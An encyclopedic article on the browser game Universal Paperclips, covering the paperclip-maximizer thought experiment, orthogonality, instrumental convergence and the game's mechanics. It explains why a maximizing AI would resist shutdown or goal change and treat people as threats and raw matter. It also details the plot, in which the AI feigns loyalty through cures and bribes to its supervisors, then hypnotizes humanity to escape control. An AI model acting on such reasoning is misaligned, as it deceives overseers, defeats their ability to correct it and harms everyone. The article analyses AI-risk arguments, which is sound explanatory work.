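# Universal Paperclips and the public understanding of the paperclip maximizer

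## The thought experiment, the genre and the designer

Universal Paperclips is a free browser game that the American designer Frank Lantz released on October 9, 2017. The player takes the role of an artificial intelligence whose one job is to make paperclips. The game starts with a single button that makes one clip per click, and it ends when the AI has turned all the matter in the universe into clips. The screen shows little besides text, numbers and buttons.

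Lantz took the premise from the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Writers on AI risk have used it since 2003 to explain how a very capable machine could destroy humanity without malice. The game introduced the example to people who had never read that literature. People who know the argument well disagree about what players learn from the game.

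### Bostrom's example

Most writers cite a short text, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford. The paper listed ways in which a superintelligence would differ from earlier technology. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. One difference was that such a machine need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal might be to serve people, but it might equally well have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist anyone who tried to change it.

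The paper mentions paperclips again near the end, where it gives a cause for the disaster. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the AI's goal system, and the AI starts turning first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The paper discusses paperclips only in these two brief passages. Bostrom nonetheless concluded that humanity would run the least overall risk by building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could then help against other dangers such as the use of nanotechnology in war.

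Bostrom may not have thought of the example first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also claims it, though not with certainty. "As far as I know, it's me," he told the podcaster Sam Harris, then added, "It could still be Bostrom." MIRI published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018). The earliest known mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent in March 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. He refers in passing to an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, and does not present the idea as new. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer, but academics write conference papers months ahead, so the dates are weak evidence of who thought of the example first. His reference list includes two works by Yudkowsky but does not credit anyone for the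 paperclips.

LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky founded, has changed its account of where the thought experiment came from. Its reference entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, now credits Yudkowsky's mailing-list post, but an earlier version credited conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom. For Bostrom, the story is about programmers who design the wrong goal, while for Yudkowsky it is about an AI that ends up with a goal nobody chose. The choice of paperclips is less disputed. Nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer, and paperclips carry none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning a war.

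### Two claims about goals

The example depends on the distinction between a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, and what it wants only as a means. Few people want to file a tax return for its own sake, but nearly everyone files one because not filing causes trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want. Bostrom (2012) used this illustration in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he named the two claims behind the paperclip story.

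He called one the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The word comes from geometry, where a point on a graph can move along one axis without moving along the other. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system can search for the best plan for any goal, so its skill at searching does not determine its goal. He allowed a few marginal exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

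In the conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by imagining that a visitor from another dimension offers our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would get very good at making paperclips. They would still grow food and do research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer clips, and they would defend themselves if attacked. Yudkowsky then imagines an AI that pursues paperclips for their own sake, without the bribe, and claims that it could be as competent as the bribed civilization. It would only need to keep working out which course of action leads to the most paperclips and then take it.

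Such an agent is easy to write down. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines its utility, the quantity it tries to raise, as proportional to the number of paperclips times the seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If clip number *i* lasts *t*ᵢ seconds, then up to a constant

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

and the agent prefers action A to action B whenever it expects a higher U from A. There is no term for people. There is no term against them either.

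People want paperclips because they are useful, but the maximizer never had that reason for wanting them. Many listeners object that anything so clever would surely notice that paperclips are pointless. Somebody on SL4, another mailing list, suggested that a paperclip-making mind might start thinking about what paperclips are for, switch from metal to plastic, then move on to report covers and finally magnetic media. The reply, under the subject line *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, was "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?"

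Bostrom addressed a more philosophical version of the worry, that there may be objective moral facts and that anyone who fully understands them may feel moved to act on them. He argued that even then, a system could lack whatever faculty it takes to understand those facts and still be a superb planner, which is enough to make it dangerous. Yudkowsky conceded that intelligence and goals are not independent in people, since making a human smarter may well change that human's values. But he claimed that they can be independent in a machine.

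The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build. Bostrom noted that it does not imply that designers can easily give an AI the goal they choose. The thesis is not alarming on its own, since it allows for an AI whose goal is to make paperclips but which sits quietly in a factory. The alarm comes from the other claim, instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, because a few means are useful for almost any goal.

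Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) had already made the core of this argument. He set out to show that AI systems with harmless goals need not be harmless. He used the word "drives" for tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom credited him with the pioneering work but disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. An agent that can reason about consequences will find these means without such an urge, just as people file tax returns without an urge to do so.

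An AI built to make paperclips has an obvious reason to stay in existence, even if it places no value on its own life, because it can make more paperclips if it is still running next year. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because if the goal changed to making staplers, it would make staplers instead. Bostrom thought this second motive more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself. If a thousand copies keep making paperclips, losing the original makes little difference. He had used the same reasoning in 2003 to reach the comforting conclusion that an AI which starts out friendly will not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness.

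Self-improvement belongs on the list because a better planner gets more of whatever it plans for. Better technology and, above all, resources belong there too. Matter and energy can be turned into factories, computers, backups or defenses, and having more of them makes hardly any goal harder to achieve.

A harmless goal then leads to the end of the world in a few steps. The AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it would not stop at any number. People might switch it off or rewrite its goal, and either would mean fewer clips, so it has a reason to get them out of the way once it can do so safely. It also has a use for people, and for the soil and oceans they live on, because more matter means more clips. Bostrom wrote in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." When the earth runs out, the AI can use the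 rest of the universe. It needs to spend its own resources on launching only one successful self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the matter it finds.

In another footnote, Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, if using resources has no downside for it and it has no better use for them, it checks that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. It can never be quite certain, so it gathers more resources and checks again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but it always adds some. The problem in this case comes from the agent's maximizing, so a modest target does not solve it.

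The argument doesn't depend on paperclips either. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that an AI set to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over the planet's resources to build computers. A proof and a pile of paperclips are very different goals, but a machine pursuing either could use the same metal and electricity.

Bostrom recognized that the argument's strength depends on the agent's situation. An agent that cannot easily gather and use resources may find that expansion isn't worth the effort. One with rivals of similar power faces strategic problems that he admitted nobody fully understood. An agent might even change its own final goal on purpose, for example to become a partner that others can trust to keep a bargain. The argument applies most strongly to a single superintelligence with advanced technology, no serious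 opposition and a goal that extends far into the future. Knowing that such an agent would seek resources is not enough to predict how it would get them.

### Games about a number going up

Lantz put this argument into a kind of game that many players and designers looked down on. An incremental game is about making a number grow and spending it to make it grow faster; players also say "clicker" or "idle game", depending on whether they mostly click or mostly wait. Matthew Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, reports a definition by the game designer Alexander King with three parts:

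1. The game has at least one currency or number.
2. That number rises at a set rate, with little or no effort.
3. The player can spend it to make it rise faster.

The third part matters most. Suppose a counter gains one unit a second, and ten units buy an upgrade that adds another unit a second. The first upgrade takes ten seconds to earn, the second takes five, and the tenth takes one. If the price stayed the same, growth would be exponential and the waiting would soon vanish, so designers make each upgrade much more expensive than the last. As a result, the player is always close to affording something.

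Many other games contain such a loop. In the Final Fantasy series, as Schmalzer points out, characters gain experience points by winning battles and need ever more points to reach the next level. Those battles require tactics, but an incremental game keeps the points without the battles. Tyler Glaiel's Number (2013) has little else. A number rises, and the player occasionally presses a button to spend some of it to make it rise faster.

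In 50 Years of Text Games, Aaron Reed's *2017* entry on Universal Paperclips traces the genre to Progress Quest (2002), a parody of online role-playing games like EverQuest. The player chose a race and a class for a hero, and the program then played itself, killing monsters and collecting equipment. People liked it, left it running in a background window all day, and traded tips on the best starting character.

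Cow Clicker (2010) had a more specific target: Facebook games such as Zynga's FarmVille. Its author, the game scholar Ian Bogost, thought these games preyed on compulsive habits and turned players into a resource. His parody gave each player a cow to click once every six hours. Each click on the cow earned a click, and friends' cows in the player's pasture brought extra clicks. According to Schmalzer, the game drew more than 50,000 players in its first few months, many of whom did not realize it was a parody. Lantz was among those who saw promise in it. Reed reports that he told Bogost how to make it more interesting and more fun, and Bogost answered, "no, that's the point, Frank."

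In 2013 designers began to do roughly what Lantz had suggested. Candy Box! opened with a count of candies that rose by one a second and two options, eating them or throwing them away. Once the player had saved enough candies, a merchant appeared, followed by quests. A Dark Room, Cookie Clicker and Kittens Game soon followed. In Cookie Clicker each click bakes a cookie, and the player spends cookies on farms, factories and mines that bake more, so they have to work out which purchase gives the best return. These games also introduced new currencies and rules at certain milestones, which gave players new problems and a sense that they were working toward something. Kittens Game, which starts very simple and grows into a model of how societies organize themselves, influenced Lantz directly. Lantz would give his game an ending, like Candy Box! and unlike Cookie Clicker, which can go on indefinitely.

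The genre suits a paperclip maximizer because a player of Cookie Clicker already tries to raise an arbitrary number and treats nearly everything else as a way of raising it. One difference is that cookies are both the score and the money, so the end and the means are the same. In Bostrom's argument they are separate, because the AI pursues safety, intelligence and matter only as ways to make more paperclips, which are its final goal.

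### Frank Lantz and nine months of JavaScript

Lantz, born in 1963, was the founding chair of the New York University Game Center and had taught game design for many years. He also designed games, and was best known for Drop7 (2009), a number puzzle for the iPhone. In 2005 he co-founded area/code, a studio whose work included games for social networks. Zynga, the maker of FarmVille, bought the studio in 2011. Before the sale, Lantz had wanted to improve Cow Clicker, a parody of games like FarmVille.

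Lantz started Universal Paperclips to learn JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Teaching left him little time for games of his own, so he set aside a weekend for the project, but it took nine months. Clicker games appealed to him partly because of their low standing. Reed quotes him as writing, "I really like that clicker games are considered garbage," and he called himself a contrarian. He also wanted to examine how repetitive, goal-driven play affects a person. The theme came from LessWrong, which he visited often and where the paperclip maximizer was a familiar idea.

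Two people helped. Bennett Foddy, a fellow game designer, built the simple combat display for the battles late in the game. Hilary Lantz, a software designer who is married to Frank Lantz and often works with him, worked out the equations for the growth curves. The flavor of the mathematics is visible in a line of code that Reed reprints. It sets how fast the AI produces creativity, one of the resources that pay for research, from its number of processors *p*:

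speed = log₁₀(p) × p^1.1 + p − 1

One processor gives a speed of zero, ten give about 22, and a hundred give about 416. Going from ten to a hundred processors therefore increases the speed about nineteenfold. Players of this genre keep buying because returns grow faster than the investment.

Lantz wrote the game in plain JavaScript, without the ready-made libraries most web developers use, and anyone can read the source in a browser. He therefore had to use the language's standard number format, which stores whole numbers exactly only up to about nine quadrillion. The game's universe holds enough matter for thirty septendecillion (3 × 10⁵⁵) paperclips. JavaScript stores only the first sixteen or so digits of a number that large. Near the end of the game, the values it can represent are about 5 × 10³⁹ apart, so adding one paperclip doesn't change the total. Lantz wanted the count to slow down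 visibly as the last matter ran out, so he wrote code that overwrites individual digits on the screen.

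## The first stage: running a business and earning human trust

In *Universal Paperclips*, the player starts a business with 1,000 inches of wire, no money and a price of 25 cents a clip. Each click turns an inch of wire into a clip, which stays in inventory until it sells. 50 Years of Text Games reprints an early screen on which the player has made 37 clips and sold eight, and has $2.00 and 963 inches of wire. Twelve more sales at that price will pay for the first AutoClipper, a $5 machine that makes clips without clicking.

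The stage ends when the AI releases a fleet of hypnotic drones and people lose control of it. A relaxed player reaches that point in three to five hours. In GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, Lantz said he had tried to make each step follow logically from the ones before and had not thought of the plot points as twists. Many of the steps in this stage are ordinary business decisions.

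### Wire, prices and customers

A new spool of 1,000 inches costs about $20, so the metal in a 25-cent clip costs two cents. The price of wire moves up and down, and players try to buy when it is low. The player-maintained Universal Paperclips Wiki gives $13 as the minimum and calls anything under $20 acceptable. A player who spends too much on machines can run out of wire with no clips left to sell. The game then offers a project called Beg for More Wire, whose description begins "Admit failure". The AI's human supervisors pay for one spool, and the AI loses a point of trust, a currency that matters a great deal later in the stage.

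Customers buy faster when clips are cheaper. The screen shows demand as a percentage called public demand, which the player can also raise by paying for marketing, at $100 for the first new level. The player should usually cut the price when unsold clips pile up, and could charge more when the inventory keeps running out. Vice pointed out that players can push demand so far beyond what they can make that constant shortages reduce their income.

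AutoClippers soon replace clicking, and research makes them faster. Players keep buying them until they have 75, even when they don't need the extra clips, because the seventy-fifth makes MegaClippers available for research. A MegaClipper makes as many clips as 500 standard AutoClippers. The first one costs $500, only a hundred times the price of the first AutoClipper. Output then exceeds demand, and according to the wiki, players may have to sell clips for four cents each or less.

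Faster machines also use up wire faster. Five research projects increase the amount of wire on each spool by 50%, 75%, 100%, 200% and finally 1,000%. The increases compound, so a spool ends up holding about 173 times as much as at the start, and the player can stop worrying about the price of wire.

### Operations, creativity and yomi

When the player has made 2,000 clips, the game displays the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled". The AI now has one processor and one unit of memory, and it can add more of both as people come to trust it.

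Research projects use up operations. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, processors determine how fast operations accumulate, and memory determines how many the AI can hold. Each unit of memory holds 1,000, so an AI with 20 units can never accumulate enough for a project that requires 25,000. An AI with a lot of memory and few processors will eventually have enough, but it may take a long time.

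Some research projects require creativity, which takes 1,000 operations to unlock. Creativity accumulates only while operations are at their maximum. Adding memory raises that maximum, so creativity stops accumulating until operations fill the new space. For fast play, the wiki recommends putting early trust into processors, saving the next few points while creativity accumulates, and then putting them all into memory at once.

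In the creativity formula that Reed reprints, each new processor adds more speed than the last. The second adds about 1.6, the eleventh about 3 and the hundredth about 5. One part of the formula adds one unit of speed for every processor after the first. The rest grows faster, and supplies more than half of the speed at ten processors and about three quarters at a hundred. Because the gains keep growing, players can easily add too many processors.

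The AI's first creative work is a limerick, which requires 10 creativity. It learns to understand human language only afterward, for 50 creativity. It then moves on to mathematics. The Hadwiger Problem, a real question about cutting a cube into smaller cubes, requires 150 creativity and leads to Hadwiger Clip Diagrams, which improve AutoClipper performance by 500%.

Quantum Computing, for 10,000 operations, gives the player a button that can add or remove operations, depending on when the player presses it. The button does nothing until the player also buys a photonic chip for another 10,000. It can then push operations above the memory limit or below zero. At −10,000, the player can choose to restart the game.

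Algorithmic Trading, which also requires 10,000 operations, opens a simple stock market. The player deposits money, chooses low, medium or high risk, and lets the AI trade. Upgrading the trading engine takes yomi, a Japanese word for "reading" that fighting-game players use for guessing an opponent's next move. The AI earns yomi through Strategic Modeling, where small programs play one another at a game with two possible moves, A and B. A table shows each side's payoff for every pair of moves, and these payoffs change between tournaments. The player picks a strategy before the tournament and earns more yomi if it scores well.

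At first the only strategy is to move at random. The player can buy seven others, and the wiki ranks BEAT LAST, which chooses the best reply to the opponent's previous move, as the best of them. It ranks TIT FOR TAT, which copies the opponent's previous move, last, although that strategy won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. Axelrod's programs played the prisoner's dilemma, where copying rewards cooperation and punishes betrayal. In Lantz's tournaments the payoffs are random, so copying an opponent's move may achieve nothing.

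Once the player has upgraded the trading engine, most of the AI's money comes from stocks. Paperclips still matter because making them earns trust.

### How to earn a hundred points of trust

The combined number of processors and units of memory cannot exceed the AI's total trust, so the player has to use each point for either speed or memory capacity. Some projects lower the total but leave the installed hardware in place, as the Universal Paperclips Wiki explains. The player then has to earn the lost points again before adding more hardware.

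The AI has two points when it reaches 2,000 clips, and it gains others at 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000. These numbers follow the Fibonacci series, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If F(*n*) is the *n*th number in the series, production alone brings the total trust to *T* at

clips = 1,000 × F(T + 1)

The player needs 89,000 clips to reach ten points of trust, because the eleventh Fibonacci number is 89 and the game multiplies it by 1,000. Twenty points take about 11 million clips, and thirty take 1.3 billion. After the first few milestones, each is about 1.6 times the one before, so every five additional points multiply the total required by about eleven.

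The AI needs 100 points of trust to release the drones. Earning them through production alone would take about 5.7 × 10²³ clips, or 18 billion years at a million clips a second. Lantz told GamesBeat that the human brain isn't really designed to understand exponential growth intuitively, and that clicker games let people handle it directly. Here, players notice that trust, which came every few minutes at the start, has almost stopped coming.

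Players can earn more trust through research. The limerick and five other early projects, including the work on cubes and language, bring one point each. The next project is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a name Lantz borrowed from Yudkowsky, who had proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In the game it takes 500 creativity, 20,000 operations and 3,000 yomi, and it earns one point. It also unlocks four much more valuable projects: cures for baldness and cancer, world peace and a solution to global warming.

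Curing baldness earns 20 points of trust and curing cancer earns 10, although the cancer cure requires 5,000 more operations. Achieving world peace earns 12 points and requires 15,000 yomi and 30,000 operations. Solving global warming earns 15 points.

Each of these projects earns points that can be used to add memory for the next. The wiki suggests starting with 21 units of memory, enough for the baldness cure, and using 12 of the cure's 20 points to reach 33. The 10 points for curing cancer raise memory to 43, and the 12 for world peace raise it to 55, enough for the 50,000 operations that global warming requires. The 15 points from that project bring memory to 70, which lets the AI hold the 70,000 operations needed for the HypnoDrones.

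Lantz planned from the start for the AI to earn human trust as a means to an end. In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, he described an AI that does amazing things to prove its loyalty to its human keepers but would "instantly throw all of it under the bus" to pursue its one true goal.

The good works still leave the player short of 100 points of trust, but after making 101 million clips the AI can start giving its supervisors money. The first gift costs $500,000 and earns one point. The price doubles each time, so the ninth costs $128 million, though the game describes every gift after the first as "Another small gift to the supervisors." The AI also earns one point for buying out its biggest rival, Global Fasteners, and another for then acquiring a full monopoly.

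The wiki works through a plan with nine gifts, which gives the following total:

| Source of trust | Main cost | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Making clips | 196 million clips | 26 |
| Six early creative projects | 760 creativity | 6 |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | 500 creativity, 20,000 operations, 3,000 yomi | 1 |
| Cure for baldness | 20,000 operations | 20 |
| Cure for cancer | 25,000 operations | 10 |
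| World peace | 30,000 operations, 15,000 yomi | 12 |
| Solution to global warming | 50,000 operations, 4,500 yomi | 15 |
| Takeover and monopoly | $11 million, 3,000 yomi | 2 |
| Nine cash gifts | $255.5 million | 9 |
| Hypno Harmonics, which costs trust | 7,500 operations | −1 |
| **Total** | | **100** |

Without the gifts, the player would need to earn 35 points of trust from production, which takes 14.9 billion clips. The nine gifts cut this to 196 million, and a tenth, for $256 million, would cut it to 121 million. Even at the opening price of 25 cents, 196 million clips would bring in only $49 million, so most of the money for the gifts usually has to come from the stock market.

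### Releasing the HypnoDrones

The drones start out as marketing. Early in the stage the player can buy a slogan that makes marketing 50% more effective and a catchy jingle that doubles its effect. Hypno Harmonics comes after the jingle and uses "neuro-resonant frequencies to influence consumer behavior". It multiplies the effect of marketing by five, and buying it uses up a point of trust as well as operations. It also leads to the HypnoDrones, described as "Autonomous aerial brand ambassadors".

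Researching the drones takes 70,000 operations, and its only immediate effect is to unlock another project, Release the HypnoDrones, which requires 100 trust. The player can complete it even if all 100 points have already gone to processors and memory, because the game deducts the points from total trust and leaves the hardware in place. Any unspent trust disappears. After the release, people can no longer limit the AI's hardware, so it no longer needs their trust.

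Players who favor processors over memory can get stuck just before this. The AI needs 70 units of memory to hold 70,000 operations, so a player with 100 points of trust can have only 30 processors. A player with 40 processors produces creativity about 44% faster than one with 30, but has only 60 units of memory. More gifts do not help, because the supervisors accept them only while trust is below 100. Players have to earn the extra points by making clips, and each point takes about 1.6 times as many clips as the last.

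*Universal Paperclips Bot*, a script by a programmer called metanomial that plays the game automatically, shows how many extra clips this mistake can require. The script keeps roughly 0.6 processors for every unit of memory, so at 100 trust it has 38 processors and 62 units of memory, eight short of what the drones require. At the same ratio, it would not reach 70 units of memory until 112 trust. A player who had reached 100 trust with the wiki's plan would have to go from 196 million clips to about 63 billion to earn the other 12 points from production.

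The script also uses quantum computing, which can make up the difference. According to the wiki, players with good timing and a little luck can reach 70,000 operations with 65 or even 60 units of memory. It advises them to try this a few times before committing more trust to memory. Players can also use Xavier Re-initialization, a project that lets them take back all the trust they have spent and divide it again. It requires 100,000 creativity, more than 130 times as much as the six early creative projects together. Players who don't have enough creativity may have to wait for more clips or start again. Vice mentions that the wrong upgrades can leave players with nothing to do except keep the game running for days.

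The wiki estimates that a player who knows all this can release the drones in about 50 minutes. By then the player has solved several of humanity's worst problems, and the AI has gained processors and memory from each solution.

### What the player sees of humanity

People appear on the screen mainly as two numbers, public demand and trust. Customers have no names, and the supervisors never speak. When the AI cures cancer, the game shows no patients. The player reads "The trick is tricking cancer into curing itself" and sees trust go up by ten.

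The only practical use of the game's public demand percentage is to help the player set a price, but two writers speculated about what it meant for the game's world. The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* bought Hypno Harmonics and watched demand rise to 886%. "I cannot tell what this means for the world at large," the reviewer wrote, then guessed that society might be collapsing in a plague of paperclip mania, or that the AI might be keeping people alive just enough to buy clips. Vice's writer wondered what kind of world would want paperclips at 30,000% demand, and whether its inhabitants had paperclip houses and paperclip religions.

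The game also doesn't explain how people lose control. In Vice's summary, the AI bribes humans into letting it take over the planet. The gifts and the trust required to release the drones fit that reading, since they suggest that people allow the release because they have come to trust the AI completely. But the game never shows anyone agreeing to it, and a player could equally suppose that the supervisors didn't know what the drones were for. The release project's description is "A new era of trust", a phrase that also appears in the description of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the project about human values.

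In the game's code, a variable called humanFlag records whether people are still in charge. The script by metanomial calls the period of human control the "Free-will era" and has no special rule for ending it. The script buys the first project on the list that it has enough resources for, whether a better slogan or the release of the HypnoDrones. After the release, the flag is 0, and each new processor uses up a gift from the AI's own swarm of drones, according to the lines of code that Reed reprints.

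## After humans: Earth's matter, self-copying probes and the two endings

After the player releases the HypnoDrones, the dollar figures, clip price, public demand and stock market disappear from the screen because the AI no longer needs to sell anything. The screen now shows the available matter, which starts at 6.00 octillion (6.00 × 10²⁷) grams. The Earth weighs about 5.97 × 10²⁷ grams, so the figure covers the whole planet, including people, who aren't listed separately.

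All the stages of *Universal Paperclips* share one web page, which contains panels for selling clips, running a power grid and designing spacecraft. The code shows or hides these panels as the game goes on.

### Building with paperclips

The AI now builds its machines out of paperclips. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, the player starts the stage with every clip made so far, including the ones customers bought. The game doesn't explain how the AI gets those back.

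Harvester drones gather matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into clips, which the player spends on more machines. The first drone of either kind costs a million clips and the first solar farm 10 million. The first factory costs 100 million, the second a billion and the seventh about 15 trillion. The player can take machines apart at any time and get back everything they cost, so a bad purchase loses time but no clips.

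Clips are now both the AI's goal and its money, like the cookies in Cookie Clicker. The game shows the total number of clips made, which doesn't fall when the player spends them, and separately the number unused. 50 Years of Text Games reprints a second-stage screen on which the AI has made 97.7 quadrillion clips and has 16.8 quadrillion unused, so the player has spent about 83% of them.

The same screen shows how the power grid works. Each factory uses 200 megawatts and each drone uses one, so 18 factories and 3,356 drones need 6,956 megawatts. The player's 179 solar farms produce 50 megawatts each, or 8,950 in total. Any surplus charges batteries, and if there isn't enough power, every machine slows down. The player can spend 20,000 creativity on a project called Momentum, which makes the machines speed up continuously as long as they have full power. On this screen they are running at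 757% of normal speed.

The harvesters are collecting 4.8 quadrillion grams a second. If 7.5 billion people weigh an average of 50 kilograms, the harvesters could gather the mass of the whole human population in less than a tenth of a second. At the same rate, they would take about 40,000 years to gather the mass of the planet.

### Flocks and gifts

Three upgrades, which the game calls drone flocking, cut that time to minutes. The first appears at 500 drones and makes every drone 100 times as effective. The second appears at 5,000 drones and multiplies their output by another 1,000. The last, Adversarial Cohesion, appears at 50,000 drones and costs 50,000 yomi. Its description is "Each drone added to the flock increases every drone's output x10".

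Taken literally, that would add a zero to the output with every new drone, and the number would soon be too large for the computer to store. The Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Drone Flocking* page explains that the game actually multiplies each drone's output by ten times the number of drones. If *d* drones of one kind each had an output of *b* before the upgrade, together they now produce

total output = d × 10d × b = 10bd²

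Doubling the number of drones therefore quadruples the work they do. The player whose screen is reprinted already had the first flocking upgrade and 2,296 harvesters. With the other two upgrades and 22,000 harvesters, nearly ten times as many, each harvester would work 220 million times as fast as before. Together they would finish harvesting the Earth in about ten minutes.

Factories get similar upgrades, so the player's main problem is keeping the steps in balance. A harvester gathers matter about 1.618 times (the golden ratio) as fast as a wire drone can process it, so players need about 1.618 wire drones for each harvester. But when one kind of drone outnumbers the other by more than 1.5 to 1, the swarm gradually becomes disorganized, and the player eventually has to spend 5,000 yomi to synchronize it. After the Adversarial Cohesion upgrade, output grows with the square of the number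 of drones, and the best ratio drops to the square root of 1.618, about 1.27.

The drones can also think. Swarm Computing, which costs 36,000 yomi and appears at 200 drones, adds a slider with "Work" at one end and "Think" at the other. Thinking drones produce gifts, and each gift pays for one processor or one unit of memory, so the AI now gets from its own machines what it used to get from human trust. The Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Swarm Gifts* page works out the rules from the game's script. For *N* drones with the slider at a share *s* of full thinking,

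gifts in each delivery = 2 × s × log₁₀(N), rounded

seconds between deliveries = 1,250 / (2 × s × ln(N))

With the slider at 100%, a hundred drones deliver four gifts every two and a quarter minutes, and a million deliver twelve every 45 seconds. Ten thousand times as many drones bring only nine times as much hardware in the same time. The slider affects both the size of a delivery and the wait for it, so at 50% the AI gets half as many gifts half as often, or a quarter of the hardware, while the drones still do half their normal work.

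Once the matter has run out, drones that are still thinking can become bored. Entertaining them takes 10,000 creativity the first time and 10,000 more each time after that. A player can also spend a million creativity to continue the limerick that earned the AI a point of trust in the first stage. The new line is "If is follows ought, it'll do what they thought", and "they" are presumably the people who built the AI.

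To leave the Earth, the player has to use up all its matter and spend 120,000 operations, 10 million megawatt-seconds of stored energy and 5 octillion clips. The Earth supplies only 6 octillion grams of matter, so a clip can weigh no more than 1.2 grams, which is realistic for a small one. By then the player has used many of the clips to build drones, factories and solar farms. Players take most of these apart to recover enough clips for the project, which dismantles the remaining facilities on Earth.

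### What a probe can do

In the third stage the AI sends out self-replicating probes. Each one costs 100 quadrillion clips, whether the player launches it or another probe builds it. The player designs the probes by dividing points of trust among eight features:

| Feature | What more points do |
|---|---|
| Speed | Probes explore faster |
| Exploration | Probes gain access to new matter faster |
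| Self-replication | Probes build more probes |
| Hazard remediation | Probes take less damage from dust, junk, radiation and decay |
| Factory production | Probes build more factories, at 100 million clips each |
| Harvester drone production | Probes build more harvesters, at 2 million clips each |
| Wire drone production | Probes build more wire drones, at 2 million clips each |
| Combat | Probes fight better; available only after research |

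Vice points out a reversal in how the game uses "trust", which the supervisors gave to the AI in the first stage and the AI now gives to its probes.

There are never enough points. The rate at which the AI finds new matter depends on speed multiplied by exploration, so six points divided equally give 3 × 3 = 9, five and one give 5, and six and zero give nothing. Yet the Universal Paperclips Wiki suggests that a player with ten points should begin with six in hazard remediation and four in self-replication, which leaves none for exploring. The fleet has to survive before it can go anywhere. Its growth rate is roughly

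growth = copies made − losses to hazards − losses to drift − losses in combat

with each term measured per probe. If the result is positive, the fleet grows exponentially. If it is negative, the fleet shrinks, and the player has to keep launching probes by hand to replace the ones that die. Research can help here as well. A project called Elliptic Hull Polytopes halves the damage from hazards, which frees a point for self-replication.

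The player buys more trust with yomi. Each purchase brings the message "WARNING: Risk of value drift increased", and a larger share of the probes begins to desert and become Drifters. This happens however the player uses the point, even if it goes to hazard remediation, which protects probes from radiation. The wiki's advice is therefore to buy only as much trust as the fleet needs to grow, which is at least eight points.

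*50 Years of Text Games* explains that trust makes probes more efficient but also more independent, and some independent probes turn against the mission. People who write about AI use the term "value drift" more broadly. Dakara's *Value drift* defines it as a change over time in the goals of a person or an AI system, often one that nobody intended. For example, an AI might start to interpret its goals differently as it learns. The game doesn't model learning. A probe that drifts abandons the paperclip goal suddenly, and the player only sees a number rise.

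Bostrom had argued that an AI able to copy itself would care even more about keeping its goal than about surviving, but none of the eight features makes a probe more loyal. The player can only buy less trust or fight the probes that leave.

A late-game screen in 50 Years of Text Games shows how this works out. The player has launched 2,385 probes, and these have 77.6 octillion descendants:

| What happened to the probes | Octillions | Share |
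|---|---|---|
| Lost to hazards | 8.8 | 11.3% |
| Lost to value drift | 5.9 | 7.6% |
| Lost in combat | 1.16 | 1.5% |
| Still with the player | 61.7 | 79.6% |

A fleet of 2,385 probes reaches 77.6 octillion after about 85 doublings. The player kept four fifths of them, so the fleet was successful. But losses grow with the fleet, and the 7.6% of probes that drifted out of the player's control number 5.9 octillion, almost one for every gram of the Earth.

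### The war with the Drifters

The fighting starts when there are more than a million Drifters. At first the player's probes can't defend themselves. The first losses unlock the Combat project, which requires 150,000 operations. A player with less than 150 units of memory may have to wait for more gifts from the swarm while the fleet shrinks.

Bennett Foddy's display shows the two sides as small squares that swarm together and disappear. The picture has a scale, because each square may stand for an enormous number of ships. The Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Combat* page gives the equations that decide each collision. When one probe meets one Drifter, the game picks a random number *r* between 0 and 1, and the probe dies if

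0.875 × r > 0.5

The probe survives 57% of the time. The OODA Loop project, named after a military term for "observe, orient, decide, act", adds 0.2 to the right-hand side per point of speed. One point raises the probe's chance of survival to 80%. With two points, the right-hand side is 0.9, so a lone Drifter can never win.

The game then makes a separate roll for the Drifter. If the player has put *c* points into combat, the Drifter dies when

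c × (0.15 × r + 0.1) > 1

With four combat points or fewer, the left-hand side cannot exceed 1, so a single probe never destroys a single Drifter. Five points give the probe a one-in-three chance, eight give it 83%, and ten make it certain. With two probes against one Drifter, the left-hand side doubles, and even three points give a 56% chance. The wiki recommends six to eight points. These come from the same budget as everything else, so the war slows replication and exploration.

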